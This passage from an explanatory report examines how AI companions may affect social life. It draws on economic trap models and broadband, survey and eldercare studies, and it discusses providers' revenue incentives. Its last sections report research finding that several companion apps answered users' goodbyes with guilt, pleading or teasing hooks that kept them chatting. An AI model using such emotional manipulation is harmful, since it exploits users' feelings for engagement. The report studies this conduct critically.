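Suppose that everyone has withdrawn. Without the internet, nobody wants to be the first to go out, because a person gets 0 by going out alone and 2 by staying in. Someone who uses an online network gets 3 even when everyone else has withdrawn, because it gives access to people elsewhere and to friends who are awake at different hours. People start to use these networks, and each person who joins becomes available to the others. Eventually everyone takes part and gets 7. The economists call this a second-best outcome because everyone would get 8 if they all met only face to face, but it is much better than 2.

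Now suppose that an AI companion raises the value of withdrawing from 2 to 4. Online networks are still worth only 3 when everyone else has withdrawn, so nobody uses them and the trap returns. In this model, the internet breaks the trap by giving people a better way to reach one another. A companion that only makes being alone more pleasant has the opposite effect, though one that introduced its users to other people could raise the value of online networks.

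Antoci and colleagues illustrate the difference with the *hikikomori*, young people in Japan who have withdrawn from social life for more than six months. Before the internet, nobody could easily spend time with them. Those who go online can at least talk to others, which adds something to other people's social lives. Someone who talks only to an AI companion may feel just as much relief, but is no more available to anyone else.

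*Online Networks, Social Interaction and Segregation* (2016) uses a related model and similarly concludes that having more ways to socialise can keep a society from reaching its best outcome, but can also save it from the trap.

Leaving isolation depends on having someone to contact. In the model in *The ecology of social interactions in online and offline environments* (Antoci, Delfino and colleagues, 2016), any kind of socialising brings no benefit if everyone else is isolated, while isolation always brings a fixed positive benefit. Once everyone is isolated, nobody gains by being the first to leave, so this outcome is always stable. It also leaves everyone worse off than any other stable outcome in which they all make the same choice. People in the model often withdraw because others are rude to them online, which makes sense for each of them but leaves fewer people for others to meet.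 An AI companion that is never rude would probably appeal most to people where such rudeness and withdrawal are common.

None of these models was built for AI companions, and treating a companion as a better way to stay at home is only an analogy. Most people who use one still see friends, so they haven't withdrawn in the economists' sense. In the models, everyone also has the same tastes and could meet anyone else. Real friendships form in small groups of people who differ in how much they enjoy an evening alone. A whole town suddenly staying at home is therefore less likely than some groups ceasing to meet while others carry on.

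### What faster broadband did to social life

Broadband offers a partial test of these ideas, because it reached whole neighbourhoods at roughly the same time. Geraci, Nardotto and colleagues studied its arrival in Britain in *Broadband Internet and Social Capital* (2018). In the 2000s, most home broadband there ran over copper telephone wires. The signal weakened with distance from the local telephone exchange, so homes farther away had lower maximum speeds. Engineers had laid out the network in the 1930s, when that distance did not affect call quality.

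The researchers followed the same people through a long-running household survey and compared 2001–2004, when few homes had broadband, with 2005–2008, when it spread quickly. The table gives the change for people who lived 2.1 km (1 SD) nearer to the exchange and so could get a faster connection.

| Activity | Share of people who did it | Change with a faster connection |
|---|---|---|
| Going to the cinema at least once a month | 12% | 5% fewer |
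| Taking part in any of six kinds of organisation | 28% | 3.6% fewer |
| Trade unions | 15% | 4.8% fewer |
| Political parties | 2% | 12.7% fewer |
| Scouts or guides | 2% | 13.8% fewer |
| Meeting friends at least once or twice a week | 87% | No significant change |
| Talking to neighbours at least once or twice a week | 80% | No significant change |

Several of these percentages are changes from a low starting point. A 13.8% fall in scouting means that about 1.7% of people took part instead of 2%. Still, distance from the exchange had no such effect before broadband spread, so other differences between the neighbourhoods are unlikely to explain it.

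Organisations lost members while friends apparently kept meeting. This is roughly what we would expect from the invented town, because a scout group needs enough leaders and children to turn up each week, while two friends can meet without anyone else. But the survey may have missed a decline in how often friends met, because Geraci and colleagues counted only whether people met friends at least once or twice a week. Somebody who went from five meetings a week to two would not appear to have changed.

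The study also can't separate the effect on broadband users themselves from spillovers, in which people react to changes in one another's behaviour. The researchers measured distance for small areas of about 650 households, so neighbours got faster connections together. If a scout group shrank, some families may have left because they preferred to be online, and others because their friends had left. The estimates include both effects, so they are a better guide to the effect on a community than a trial that gives a new technology to isolated individuals.

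Results from other countries are less negative. Geraci and colleagues cite a German study by Bauernschuster and colleagues, which found no sign that broadband displaced offline relationships. *Online networks destroy social trust* (Sabatini and Sarracino, 2014) used Italian household surveys from 2010 and 2011 and found that people who used social networks, chats and forums met their friends more often but trusted strangers less. The study used differences in broadband coverage caused by terrain to check that sociable people weren't simply more likely to join. This only partly solves the problem, since broadband also brings films, games and news, any of which could affect how often people go out.

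Geraci and colleagues suggest that timing explains much of the disagreement. In the internet's early years, going online mostly meant reading or watching something alone, or exchanging emails. Social networks later made it easier to stay in touch and arrange to meet. Effects on a community can even reverse. In Italy, according to research Geraci and colleagues describe, broadband at first reduced political and civic engagement, then gave rise to new political movements that organised online.

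In their effect on other people, AI companions are closer to television or the early web than to Facebook. If Ana spends an hour messaging friends, they get her company too, and one of them may suggest dinner. An hour with an AI companion benefits other people only through what she does afterwards.

### Products people would rather not have around

People can use a product every day and still wish it didn't exist. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) found this with TikTok and Instagram in an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students. They call such a product a "product market trap".

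In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) asked students how much they would need to be paid to give up an app for four weeks. They told the students that they would later draw an offer at random and carry it out only if it was at least as much as the student had asked for, so students had nothing to gain by exaggerating. On average, users wanted $55 to give up TikTok and $47 to give up Instagram while everyone else kept using them, which means the apps were valuable by the usual economic measure.

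The answers changed when students were asked about deactivating the app for all participating students at their university, including themselves. TikTok users would then have paid an average of $24 to have it deactivated, and Instagram users $6. Non-users were even keener, with 83% willing to pay something to remove TikTok and 56% to remove Instagram.

These figures imply that being left out makes people much worse off. The average TikTok user is $55 better off on the app than as the only student to quit, and would be another $24 better off if no students had it. Being the only student without TikTok is therefore $79 worse than being on a campus where nobody has it. For Instagram, the difference is $53. Among users who wanted an app gone but stayed on it, 76% of those on Instagram and 40% of those on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason.

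The students' answers weren't entirely consistent. Sixty per cent of TikTok users put a negative value on having it on campus, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. They may have found it hard to imagine either situation, and college students probably feel more pressure to keep up with one another than most adults do. But they didn't object to popular apps in general, since only 5% would have preferred a world without Maps.

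AI companions could create a similar trap in another way. Once everyone in the invented town stays in, a resident would lose 2 points by being the only one to give up her companion, so she keeps it. But everyone would gain 4 points if they all went out again. Researchers who asked residents only how much they would need to be paid to give up their own companions would conclude that companions had made the town better off.

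However, people without an AI companion should face less pressure than people without Instagram. A student who isn't on Instagram misses jokes, photos and invitations that others have seen. Ana's private chats with an AI contain nothing that her friends need to keep up with. They lose only if she becomes less available or less interested in them, which they might take months to notice. Even then, they would have little reason to connect a quieter social life with an app they have never seen her use.

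### How to find out whether companions have this effect

No study seems to have measured what happens to the friends and relatives of people who use AI companions. Zhang and colleagues followed Character.AI users for a year, but those users reported only their own well-being and time with others. The French and Stanford trials also surveyed only their participants.

Those two trials still provide some indirect evidence. If participants in France saw less of their friends because they chatted with an AI every day, those friends also saw less of them. If Americans who gave up ChatGPT called relatives for recipes, the relatives got a conversation too. But nobody asked the friends and relatives what they did instead. A friend who would have met Ana on Friday may have gone out with someone else and had just as good a time.

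National surveys are unlikely to detect effects on the people around users yet, because only about one American adult in twenty uses chatbots for companionship. If each of these users spent 10% less time with other people as a result, someone whose friends use chatbots this way at the average rate would lose 0.5% of their socialising, or about ten seconds of the daily average of 35 minutes. The loss could be much larger in a group of friends who nearly all use companions. Everyday use of general-purpose assistants may matter more because many more people use them.

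Ordinary randomised trials aren't designed to find spillovers. Researchers usually recruit people who don't know one another, so any harm to friends falls on people outside the study. If participants do know one another, those given an AI companion may stay in more, leaving their friends in the comparison group with less company. Both groups would then become more isolated, and the difference between them would understate the harm.

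A better trial would randomly assign whole communities, such as student halls or retirement villages. Researchers would offer a free AI companion to most residents in some communities, and to a few or none in others. They would compare the residents who received no offer in each kind of community. If those residents ate alone more often where most of their neighbours had companions, that would be direct evidence of a harmful spillover. If they ate alone less often, perhaps because their neighbours had grown more confident, the companions would have helped even people who didn't use them.

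The researchers could also ask people Bursztyn and colleagues' two questions, one about giving up their own companion while others keep theirs, and one about removing companions from the whole community. If people would need to be paid to give up their own but would pay to remove everyone's, they would be in a trap, at least in their own opinion.

Such a trial needs far fewer people if a large share of residents get a companion. Suppose a companion reduces its user's human contact by 0.1 SD and the user's friends can't replace the lost time. If one in five of a person's friends has a companion, that person's contact falls by about 0.02 SD, and a simple comparison would need about 39,000 people in each group to detect this reliably. If four in five friends have one, the fall is 0.08 SD and about 2,450 people in each group would be enough. Both sample sizes would have to be larger in practice,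 because people who live in the same place tend to have similar social lives.

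## Who gains and who loses among isolated people

A trial in a retirement village could find no average effect even if AI companions greatly helped some residents and harmed others. The effect on people with few or no friends is the most likely to differ from the average. There is one economic reason to expect companions to suit these people well, and another to expect companions to suit them badly.

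### Little contact to lose, but a friend to find

Someone who sees few people has little human contact for an AI companion to displace. Suppose a companion reduces each user's time with other people by a quarter. Ana, who sees friends for four hours a week, loses an hour with them. Her uncle lives alone and sees only her, for an hour a week, so he loses 15 minutes. A person who sees nobody has no such time to lose.

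But losing 15 minutes may hurt the uncle more than losing an hour hurts Ana. If halving someone's contact hurts about as much whether they start with eight hours or one, then losing a quarter of it, which is 15 minutes for him and two hours for her, should also hurt them about equally.

The uncle may also miss out on new friends. People with few ties have the most to gain from a new one, and a companion could lead them to stop looking. Suppose a new friend would make each month 6 points better for the uncle, and friendships at his age last 20 months on average. He could look for a friend at a weekly club, but the effort and nerves would make each month 5 points worse. He thinks he has a 5% chance of making a friend in any month. The expected benefit of going is therefore 0.05 × 20 × 6 = 6 points a month, which is more than the 5 points he loses, so he goes.

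Then he gets a companion that makes each month without a friend 2 points better. A friend would now add only 4 points a month, so going to the club is worth 0.05 × 20 × 4 = 4 points. That is less than the 5 points he still loses by going, so he stays at home.

The table gives his average points a month in the long run, if he stops going to the club whenever he has a friend.

| What the uncle does | If his monthly chance of a friend is 5% | If it is 10% |
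|---|---|---|
| Goes to the club, with no companion | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| Stays at home with the companion | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Has the companion and still goes to the club | 1.5 | 3.0 |

If he is right about his chances, the companion makes him better off and giving up the club is sensible. If he underestimates them by half, the companion leaves him slightly worse off than before, and well short of what he could have had. This mistake is plausible because lonely people tend to expect encounters to go badly. The companion is equally good company in both columns, so the harm in this example comes from his pessimism about other people.

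### Compensation and enhancement

Researchers call the pattern compensation when isolated people gain most from a technology, and enhancement, or "the rich get richer", when well-connected people do. Some also use "compensation" for the weaker claim that isolated people are more eager to use the technology. Evidence for the weaker claim is easier to find, but the most eager users may not be the ones who benefit.

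Early research on the internet suggested that it favored people who were already outgoing or well supported. *The Loneliness Divide* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes two studies by Robert Kraut and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University. In 1998 they reported that people who had just gone online became slightly lonelier and more depressed. By 2002 those effects had mostly faded, but in a second, larger sample, internet use predicted better outcomes for extraverts and people with plenty of support, and worse outcomes for introverts and people with little support.

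The comparison with AI companions is imperfect because, as SmarterArticles points out, a 1990s chat room was full of other people, whereas a companion doesn't lead users to anyone else. That could make things worse for isolated users. But well-connected people got more out of email partly because they had more people to write to, and they don't have that advantage with a companion app, which gives everyone the same attentive partner.

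### Character.AI users with few confidants

The team that followed Character.AI users for a year had also studied those with few friends. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used the app. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the results in August 2026. They asked how many friends and relatives each person could talk to about private matters, and averaged six answers, on topics such as mood, loneliness and belonging, into a well-being score.

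About 12% of participants said companionship was their main reason for using chatbots. Their well-being was 0.48 points lower than that of others who used chatbots as intensively, a gap about as large as the one between single people and those with a partner. Companionship use was also associated with lower well-being whether the researchers identified it from people's descriptions of their chatbots or from chat logs that 237 participants shared.

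People with fewer confidants did not use chatbots more intensively, but they were more likely to want companionship from them and more willing to share personal things. Non-binary users were 18 percentage points more likely than women to want mainly companionship, which would make sense if they had less support elsewhere. Single people don't fit this pattern, since they were 5 points less likely than people with partners to want mainly companionship.

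Isolated people turned to chatbots for company, but there was no sign that they gained or lost more by it than others. Using chatbots for companionship was associated with lower well-being to about the same degree among people with many confidants and people with few. The estimated difference was 0.07 points for each standard deviation in the number of confidants, with a margin of error from −0.14 to 0.28. The researchers calculated that the data were about 6.5 times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one.

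Other accounts of the research give a different impression. An earlier abstract by Zhang, Zhao and Hancock lists a lack of human support among the conditions that strengthened the link. Stanford University's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* states that people with small networks "felt more lonely after seeking emotional support from chatbots". The survey measured well-being only once, so it cannot show whether people became lonelier after using chatbots.

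Disclosure made a clearer difference. Among people who mainly wanted companionship, well-being was about 0.3 points lower for each standard deviation increase in willingness to disclose, while among other users it was slightly higher. In the shared logs, 61% of highly personal conversations involved emotional distress and 18% involved suicidal thoughts. One user recalled foster parents calling them "bad" and asked whether the chatbot could be a "pretend parent". Someone with that much to confide would probably have had low well-being even without Character.AI. The difference appeared only when the researchers classified users by their stated main purpose, and only about 130 named companionship.

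Intensive use, for any purpose, was associated with higher well-being, most strongly among people with few confidants. For each standard deviation (SD) increase in intensity, well-being was about 0.36 points higher among people with a small network (1 SD below average) and 0.14 points higher among those with a large one. This looks like compensation. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a sign of substitution, because having more confidants was associated with a smaller gain in well-being among heavy users, and both descriptions fit the numbers. The intensity score also includes how attached people felt to their chatbots, so it may partly reflect enthusiasm.

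### Why one survey can't identify the winners

A one-time survey can mislead about who benefits from an AI companion even more easily than about the average effect. Suppose a companion raises every user's well-being by 0.5 points. Isolated people, whose well-being is 4, try it because nobody else is around. Connected people, whose well-being is usually 6, try it only when it has fallen to 4 because of a serious problem they don't want to tell their friends about. Users in both groups end up at 4.5, so the survey would show isolated users 0.5 points above isolated non-users and connected users 1.5 points below connected non-users, even though the companion helped both groups equally.

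Isolated users then score 4.5, half a point more than isolated non-users. Connected users also score 4.5, but that is 1.5 points less than connected non-users. The survey suggests that companions help isolated people and harm connected people, although they helped both groups equally. If isolated people were the ones who waited for a crisis, the survey would wrongly suggest the opposite.

Adjusting for age, income or number of friends doesn't solve this problem, because the two groups differ in why they started. Surveying the same people repeatedly helps if the first survey comes before they start. Zhang and colleagues followed people for a year, but the participants had already used Character.AI for at least a month when they were recruited.

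### The argument that companions will deepen inequality

In September 2026, *Nature Human Behaviour* also published *How AI companions could deepen social inequality*, by Zhang Qiyang, Zhang Renwen and Liu Nan, of three universities in Singapore. According to SmarterArticles, which draws on the universities' statement, the researchers argue that people with strong relationships use a companion to support them, for example by rehearsing a hard conversation or managing stress until a friend is free. People who are lonely or can't get mental health care, they argue, use it in place of human support, so they get less practice with people and their social skills decline. The researchers call this "social deskilling".

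They also borrow a model from safety science in which harm happens when the weaknesses in several layers of protection line up. Suppose that an app's safeguards miss one dangerous conversation in ten, that a user's friends miss half of those, and that her doctor misses half of what is left. For someone with all three protections, 2.5% of dangerous conversations go unnoticed. For someone using the same app with neither friends nor a doctor, 10% do. This part of the argument is strong because it applies even if isolated people use the companion no more often than other people. The Singapore researchers consider weak regulation the most urgent gap, and their recommendations include age-appropriate design and mandatory procedures for users in crisis.

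The paper organises existing evidence without adding a new experiment. Its starting point has some support, since Character.AI users with fewer confidants sought more companionship from chatbots. The evidence that this leads to less human contact is weaker. According to SmarterArticles, 90% of the Replika users whom Maples and colleagues surveyed were lonely, but about three times as many reported more or better contact with people as reported displacement. The survey left out people who had given up Replika early, but its results still don't fit well with a theory of replacement.

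The best evidence for enhancement comes from the study of Chinese vocational students. For part of that study, chatbot support predicted lower loneliness only among students who also had plenty of human support. People can improve their social skills by practising with software that gives feedback, but that doesn't show that talking to software without feedback causes deskilling, the loss of those skills.

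Inequality can also grow without anybody losing. If companions made connected people 2 points better off and isolated people 1 point better off, the gap would widen, but taking companions away would hurt both groups. The Singapore researchers make the stronger claim that isolated people are the most exposed to harm.

### Older adults living alone

For a widow who lives alone, an AI companion probably replaces television or silence during most of the day. The neuroscientist Allison Sekuler says AI isn't a perfect substitute for human company but can "supplement" it for people living alone (Desai, 2026, *How AI can help alleviate loneliness and dementia in seniors*).

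The best-known attempt to supply companions to older people is in New York. In May 2022 the state announced that it would give residents more than 800 ElliQ robots for free, according to WAMC (2023). ElliQ talks with its users, jokes about being a robot and remembers what they tell it. Fifteen months later, the state's Office for the Aging (NYSOFA) and Intuition Robotics, which makes the robot, published the main result in *NYSOFA's Rollout of AI Companion Robot ElliQ Shows 95% Reduction in Loneliness* (2023).

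If the 95% figure means average loneliness fell by that much, it is very hard to believe. In De Freitas and colleagues' week-long experiment, loneliness fell by about 16% between the start and end of a chat, and UBC's students became about 9% less lonely after two weeks of texting a classmate. The figure is more plausible as the share of users who said they felt less lonely, but that could include people who felt only a little better.

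The number of users is also unclear. ICAA's *[ROBOPAL] ElliQ cuts loneliness by 95% among NYC older adults* (2023) describes a year-long pilot with more than 800 New Yorkers and says the data on their well-being are unpublished. But nearly two months after the announcement, Fortune (2023) reported that more than 300 of a planned 834 people had received a robot.

The lack of a comparison group is a more serious problem. Tilacum's *AI Companions and Elder Loneliness* points out that the programme had none, that users reported their own loneliness, and that the robot's maker was a partner in the work. People often join such a programme at a low point, and many would have felt better some months later anyway. Fortune interviewed a woman whose husband of 65 years had died the previous November. She wondered whether she could have got through the following months without ElliQ. It may well have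 comforted her, but grief also tends to ease with time. Users who disliked the robot may also have stopped answering questions about it.

New York could have created a comparison group at little cost. In September 2023 the agency still had about 500 ElliQ robots to hand out, and it could have drawn lots to decide who got one first, then compared those who had one with those still waiting. In October 2026 UTMB (2026), a medical university in Texas, was recruiting older adults to test whether ElliQ helps them manage their health at home.

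NUS's *Can AI help improve care for older adults?* (2025) describes an experiment in Singapore by Yi-Chieh Lee, in which older adults felt less lonely when they helped an AI companion with its tasks. The finding bears on whether older people need to give support as well as receive it. If it holds over longer periods, a companion could supply some of the satisfaction of being useful, even though it doesn't really need help.

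### Fewer ties, larger differences

*Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* provides the clearest sign of compensation. The researchers surveyed 427 people aged 60 and over in Guangzhou, 168 of whom had used AI for company or reassurance in the past three months. Most used Doubao, a general-purpose assistant. The researchers scored each person's human ties from 0 to 30, based on how many friends and relatives they saw, confided in and could ask for help. They measured loneliness on the same 3-to-9 scale as the French trial, and adjusted for age, education, health, recent bereavement and other circumstances.

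| Human ties | Loneliness of non-users | Loneliness of users | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (a quarter of people scored lower) | 6.7 | 5.1 | −1.6 |
| 16 (the middle of the group) | 6.0 | 4.9 | −1.1 |
| 20 (a quarter scored higher) | 5.3 | 4.7 | −0.7 |

AI users were less lonely than non-users at every level of social connection, and the difference was more than twice as large among people with few ties. Well-connected people have less loneliness to reduce, but this probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, because those who didn't use AI still averaged more than two points above the bottom of the scale. Help from relatives in using the app doesn't explain the pattern either, because it became stronger when the researchers left out users who had help.

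The differences are too large to accept as effects of AI. The 1.6-point difference among people with few ties is nearly 1 SD, almost ten times the change in loneliness in the Stanford trial. It also runs in the opposite direction, since the Stanford participants became less lonely when they gave up AI. Some of the gap must reflect who chooses to use AI. Users in Guangzhou were better educated than non-users and more confident with smartphones. They may also have been more outgoing or more hopeful, which the survey didn't measure.

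The Guangzhou researchers compared companionship users with everyone else, most of whom may never have tried a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues compared companionship users only with other Character.AI users, many of whom used it for fun. Someone who writes stories with chatbots every evening may be happier than someone who confides in one, and both may be happier than someone who does neither. The two studies can therefore have different results without contradicting each other.

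In Guangzhou, users who were more dependent on the app were lonelier. The researchers measured dependence on a 5-point scale, asking, for example, whether users felt unsettled when the app was unavailable and struggled to stop chatting. Each extra point was associated with about 0.75 points more loneliness. At that rate, two extra points would cancel almost the whole advantage of users with few ties. But people may become dependent because they are lonely.

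The survey also probably missed the most isolated people. The researchers recruited through health centres and community activities, which housebound people rarely attend, and only 67 participants lived alone.

### Teenagers

Teenagers usually see each other at school every day, so an AI companion is more likely to replace particular conversations than to leave them without company. A girl whose friend has ignored her might ask the companion what to say instead of talking to her mother, another friend or the friend herself. Disabled World's *AI Companions May Stunt How Teens Learn Relationships* (2026) presents a commentary from Arizona State University that draws on survey data and a panel of high-school students. The commentary argues that taking such questions to chatbots could change how young people learn to handle friendships, family conflict and romance.

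The commentary describes a risk but doesn't measure it. The large trials of AI conversation recruited adults, and Zhang and colleagues' Character.AI users were all 18 or over. The closest experimental evidence is Cheng and colleagues' finding that a flattering AI made people less willing to make amends after a conflict. If it has the same effect on 15-year-olds, even a small drop in willingness could matter more, because they are still learning how to end a quarrel, a skill they will need all their lives. But they may also stop using the AI sooner than an older person with fewer alternatives.

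Some teenagers tell an AI companion things they would otherwise tell nobody, as a girl who is afraid of her parents might. *Chatbots can't hug* (Alvaro, 2026) reports that more than 40% of young Australians say they feel lonely, and that one in seven have felt persistently lonely for over two years. For those who have been lonely for less time, the main danger may be that a companion eases a difficult few months in which they would otherwise have made friends. The one in seven have already gone two years without finding enough company, so they have less to lose by trying a companion.

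### Disability and social anxiety

Disability can raise the full price of seeing people. Ana's dinner costs her $40 for each hour with her friend. If she needed a $40 accessible taxi and an extra hour to get ready and travel, each hour with her friend would cost $60, three times as much as an hour with an AI companion. She would probably go out less, with or without AI, so a companion would replace fewer dinners. It could still replace phone and video calls, which cost her no more than they cost anyone else.

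In the Guangzhou survey, 16% of users had difficulty with everyday activities, compared with 17% of non-users, so there is little sign that disabled people use companions more. The researchers adjusted for disability but didn't test whether disabled people benefit more. For people with dementia, relief may depend on forgetting that the companion is software, which makes it hard to say whether they have agreed to use it.

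A companion can harm socially anxious people in a different way, because they could reach other people but dread it. At first they lose little contact, since the companion mostly replaces encounters they would have avoided anyway. But they are also the most likely to become like Ana's uncle, who underestimates his chances and stops going to the club. Programs that make users practise with people, or grade their replies, have helped some autistic and anxious participants in small studies, but an ordinary companion doesn't require that effort.

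### When the alternative is nothing

Someone who can't afford a therapist or a paid carer may have no help at all without a free companion. In De Freitas and colleagues' 15-minute experiment, talking to an AI companion did no more good than talking to another person, but it left people nearly 12 points better off than doing nothing, after adjusting for where each group began. So a person without a good listener nearby could gain a great deal from the companion, while someone with a good listener would gain almost nothing.

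That calculation covers only 15 minutes. After two weeks, UBC students who talked to a supportive chatbot were no less lonely than those who wrote a sentence a day in a journal, which is also free. Poorer people may also have the most spare time and the fewest affordable ways to fill it, so they could come to rely more on an AI companion.

A free service doesn't automatically reach people on low incomes. In Guangzhou, 27% of AI companionship users had a monthly income below 3,000 yuan, compared with 31% of non-users. The education gap was much wider, as 18% of users had no more than primary schooling, compared with 31% of non-users. About a quarter of users needed help from someone else to use the app. Older people with little education and nobody to set up a phone for them may go without AI companionship as well as human help.

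### Companions in place of visits

Even if an AI companion is better than no company, it may be worse than a weekly visitor. An official with a limited budget could still justify ending the visits by arguing that a companion is better than nothing. The philosopher Robert Sparrow of Monash University told Alvaro that companions could become "a cheap substitute for genuine human connection and care". In Medianet (2026), he argues that offering people "AI imaginary friends" in place of real reform "lets governments off the hook".

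Replacing visits with AI companions can look efficient even when it hurts the people who depend most on visits. Suppose a city spends $130,000 a year on weekly visits to 100 people who live alone. If a companion costs $300 a year, the same money would supply 433 people. If a year of visits is worth 10 points to each person and a year with a companion is worth 3, the total benefit rises from 1,000 points to about 1,300. But the 100 people who lose their visitor drop from 10 points to 3, and the gains go to 333 others who had neither before.

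The total rises only if the companion benefits each user by more than 2.3 points. Suppose the city measured loneliness straight after a chat and found a benefit of 3 points, when the lasting benefit was only 1. It would report an improvement even though the programme had cut the total by more than half. A figure like New York's 95% can't show whether a programme raises or lowers the total.

Greg Olsen, who ran New York State's Office for the Aging, told WAMC that the robot ElliQ was cost-effective compared with other efforts to help older people, which could justify replacing those efforts with robots. But in Audacy's *‘Epidemic of loneliness’*, he describes the new technology as "building on existing core services". Neither statement is evidence that the state cut visits or kept them. To show which happened, the agency would have to publish the hours of visits and home care that people received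 before and after their robot arrived.

Families could make the same swap even when no budget is involved. When the widow in the Fortune article fell in her television room, ElliQ heard her and phoned a neighbour, then her daughter in another state. A daughter who knows the robot will call for help might worry less and stop ringing every evening. Or she might ring just as often but spend less of each call checking that her mother is safe.

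The usual reply to Sparrow is that lonely people need relief now, and that better services may never come or may come too late for an 85-year-old. The bioethicist Nancy Berlinger, whom Osmonbekov quotes on the New York programme, accepts that a chatbot can't replace the richness of human relationships, but adds that "it's not nothing".

Both positions depend on how likely the visits are. Suppose a woman without visits has a 5% chance each year of getting them, they would then continue, and giving her a companion would end that chance because officials would consider her problem solved. With the companion, she gets 3 points every year. By waiting, she would average 0.5 points in the first year and about 1 in the second, and her expected total would not overtake the companion's until the fourteenth year. If her yearly chance were 20%, it would do so by the end of the third year.

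An isolated woman on a waiting list for visits would have to choose between a visitor and an AI companion only if officials treated the companion as a service. If the agency gave her the companion and kept her place on the list, she could have relief now and the same chance of a visitor later.

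## Why providers charge nothing and what rules could change

The city in that example would pay $300 a year for each companion, but many people who use AI for company pay nothing. The provider still has to pay for the computing. Bennett School of Public Policy's *AI companions are breaking hearts. Policy hasn’t noticed* (2025) reports that Character.AI says it handles 20,000 queries a second, or about 1.7 billion a day. If each reply cost only a hundredth of a cent, the company would pay about $63 million a year.

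### Where the money comes from

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp studied six popular apps in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025). The apps earn money mainly from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising. At the time, PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai carried advertisements, and all the apps except Flourish sold extras. Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter includes a social purpose.

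A free version can pay for itself by attracting a few subscribers. Suppose 1,000 people each chat for 20 hours a month, and each hour costs the company 1 cent. If 5% of them subscribe at $15 a month, the company spends $200 and receives $750, enough to let the other 950 chat for free. More people also try an app when it is free, and some of them will pay later to keep a companion that has learned about them.

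Conversations are also valuable to companies, which can use them to improve their models or choose advertisements. People tell a companion things they would not type into a shop's search box. California's new law on children and chatbots (full text in CalMatters, 2026) will stop companies from selling personal information gathered from children's chats or using it to target advertising at those children.

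### When longer chats bring in more money

A company's monthly profit per user is roughly

q × F + (a − c) × h

where q is the share of users who subscribe, F is the fee, a is advertising revenue per hour, c is the cost of an hour of chat and h is the hours each user spends chatting. If advertising brings in 4 cents an hour and chat costs 1 cent, the company gains 3 cents from every extra hour. Without advertising it loses a cent, so a flat subscription seems to remove any reason to prolong conversations.

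But q may depend on h, because people who chat more may be more likely to subscribe or renew. With a $15 fee, an extra hour a month for every user pays for itself if it leads one more user in 1,500 to subscribe. While chat is this cheap, a flat subscription weakens the incentive only a little. The effect is larger if each hour is expensive to provide, or if people subscribe for another reason, such as help with their work. De Freitas and colleagues note that companion apps have long sessions but lose many users over time, so their owners have reason to worry about renewals.

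The company gains the same 3 cents whether Ana's extra hour comes from television or from her friends, so it has no direct reason to isolate her, but it could still end up doing so. In the earlier example, Ana ended up spending about three times as long with the companion that reduced her human contact as with the one that increased it. If a company funded by advertising tested both versions and kept the one people used more, it would choose the harmful one, even if nobody there wanted to harm her.

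Knox and colleagues also list commercial incentives among the causes of harmful companions. They distinguish what a person wants now from what the person wants to want, and give the example of handing a cigarette to a smoker who is trying to quit. Hours of use measure only what a person wants now.

### When users say goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues looked for this incentive at the moment a user tries to leave. They first checked whether people say goodbye to software at all. People did so in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of those with two newer companions. They said goodbye in more than half of the longest conversations.

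The researchers then had GPT-4o play a user, exchange four pairs of messages with a companion, and say it was leaving. They recorded the companion's reply and ran this test 200 times for each app. Two of the researchers read every reply and marked those that put emotional pressure on the user, for example through guilt or a hint that the user would miss something.

| App | Goodbyes that met with emotional pressure | Carried advertising |
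|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | Yes |
| Talkie | 57% | Yes |
| Replika | 31% | No |
| Character.AI | 26.5% | No |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No |

The average excluding Flourish was 37%. Advertising doesn't explain the apps' ranking, since Chai carried ads and had the lowest rate of the five commercial apps. The audit also can't show that the companies wanted these replies. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and users write many of Character.AI's characters. A language model playing a possessive boyfriend may beg the user to stay because such characters do so in fiction. But Flourish's result suggests that a company can avoid these replies.

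To test whether the pressure works, the team had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion built on GPT-4. Each person then sent a goodbye and received one of six replies, chosen at random. They could leave at once or chat for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Average extra time (seconds) | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A polite goodbye | 16 | 0.2 |
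| A hint that there is one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 |
| A grab at the user's arm and a refusal to let go | 63 | 1.6 |
| A complaint about not getting an answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving so soon | 43 | 1.0 |
| A plea that Jessie needs the user | 42 | 0.9 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the polite one. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, while anger led people to write more after the other replies. Enjoyment explained none of these effects. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people wrote back, and in about three-quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite about it, and some reassured Jessie.

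The participants left because the researchers told them to, not because they had somewhere to be, so people with plans might ignore such replies. The extra time is also short. Even if the hint kept Ana for 82 more seconds every evening, it would add less than ten minutes a week. If that time replaced her other leisure activities in the usual proportions, she would lose about one minute of socialising a week. A companion that made her feel guilty about leaving could have a larger effect by changing how often she came back, but the experiment covered only one session.

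In a later experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that these tactics also made people feel manipulated and more inclined to abandon the app or criticise it to others. Needy and coercive replies provoked these reactions most strongly. Companies that care about their reputation may therefore drop the clumsiest tactics but continue hinting that there is more to say, which kept people chatting longest.

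### A companion that its owner can change

When Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, users described something like grief, according to research that De Freitas and colleagues cite. Friends also change or move away, but one company's decision changed many people's companions at once, and the users who relied on Replika most had the least other support.

A company can also use this dependence to raise its price. If starting again with a new companion would be as bad for Ana as losing $100, she would put up with a lot before leaving. She would be in a stronger position if she could take her companion's memory of her to another app.

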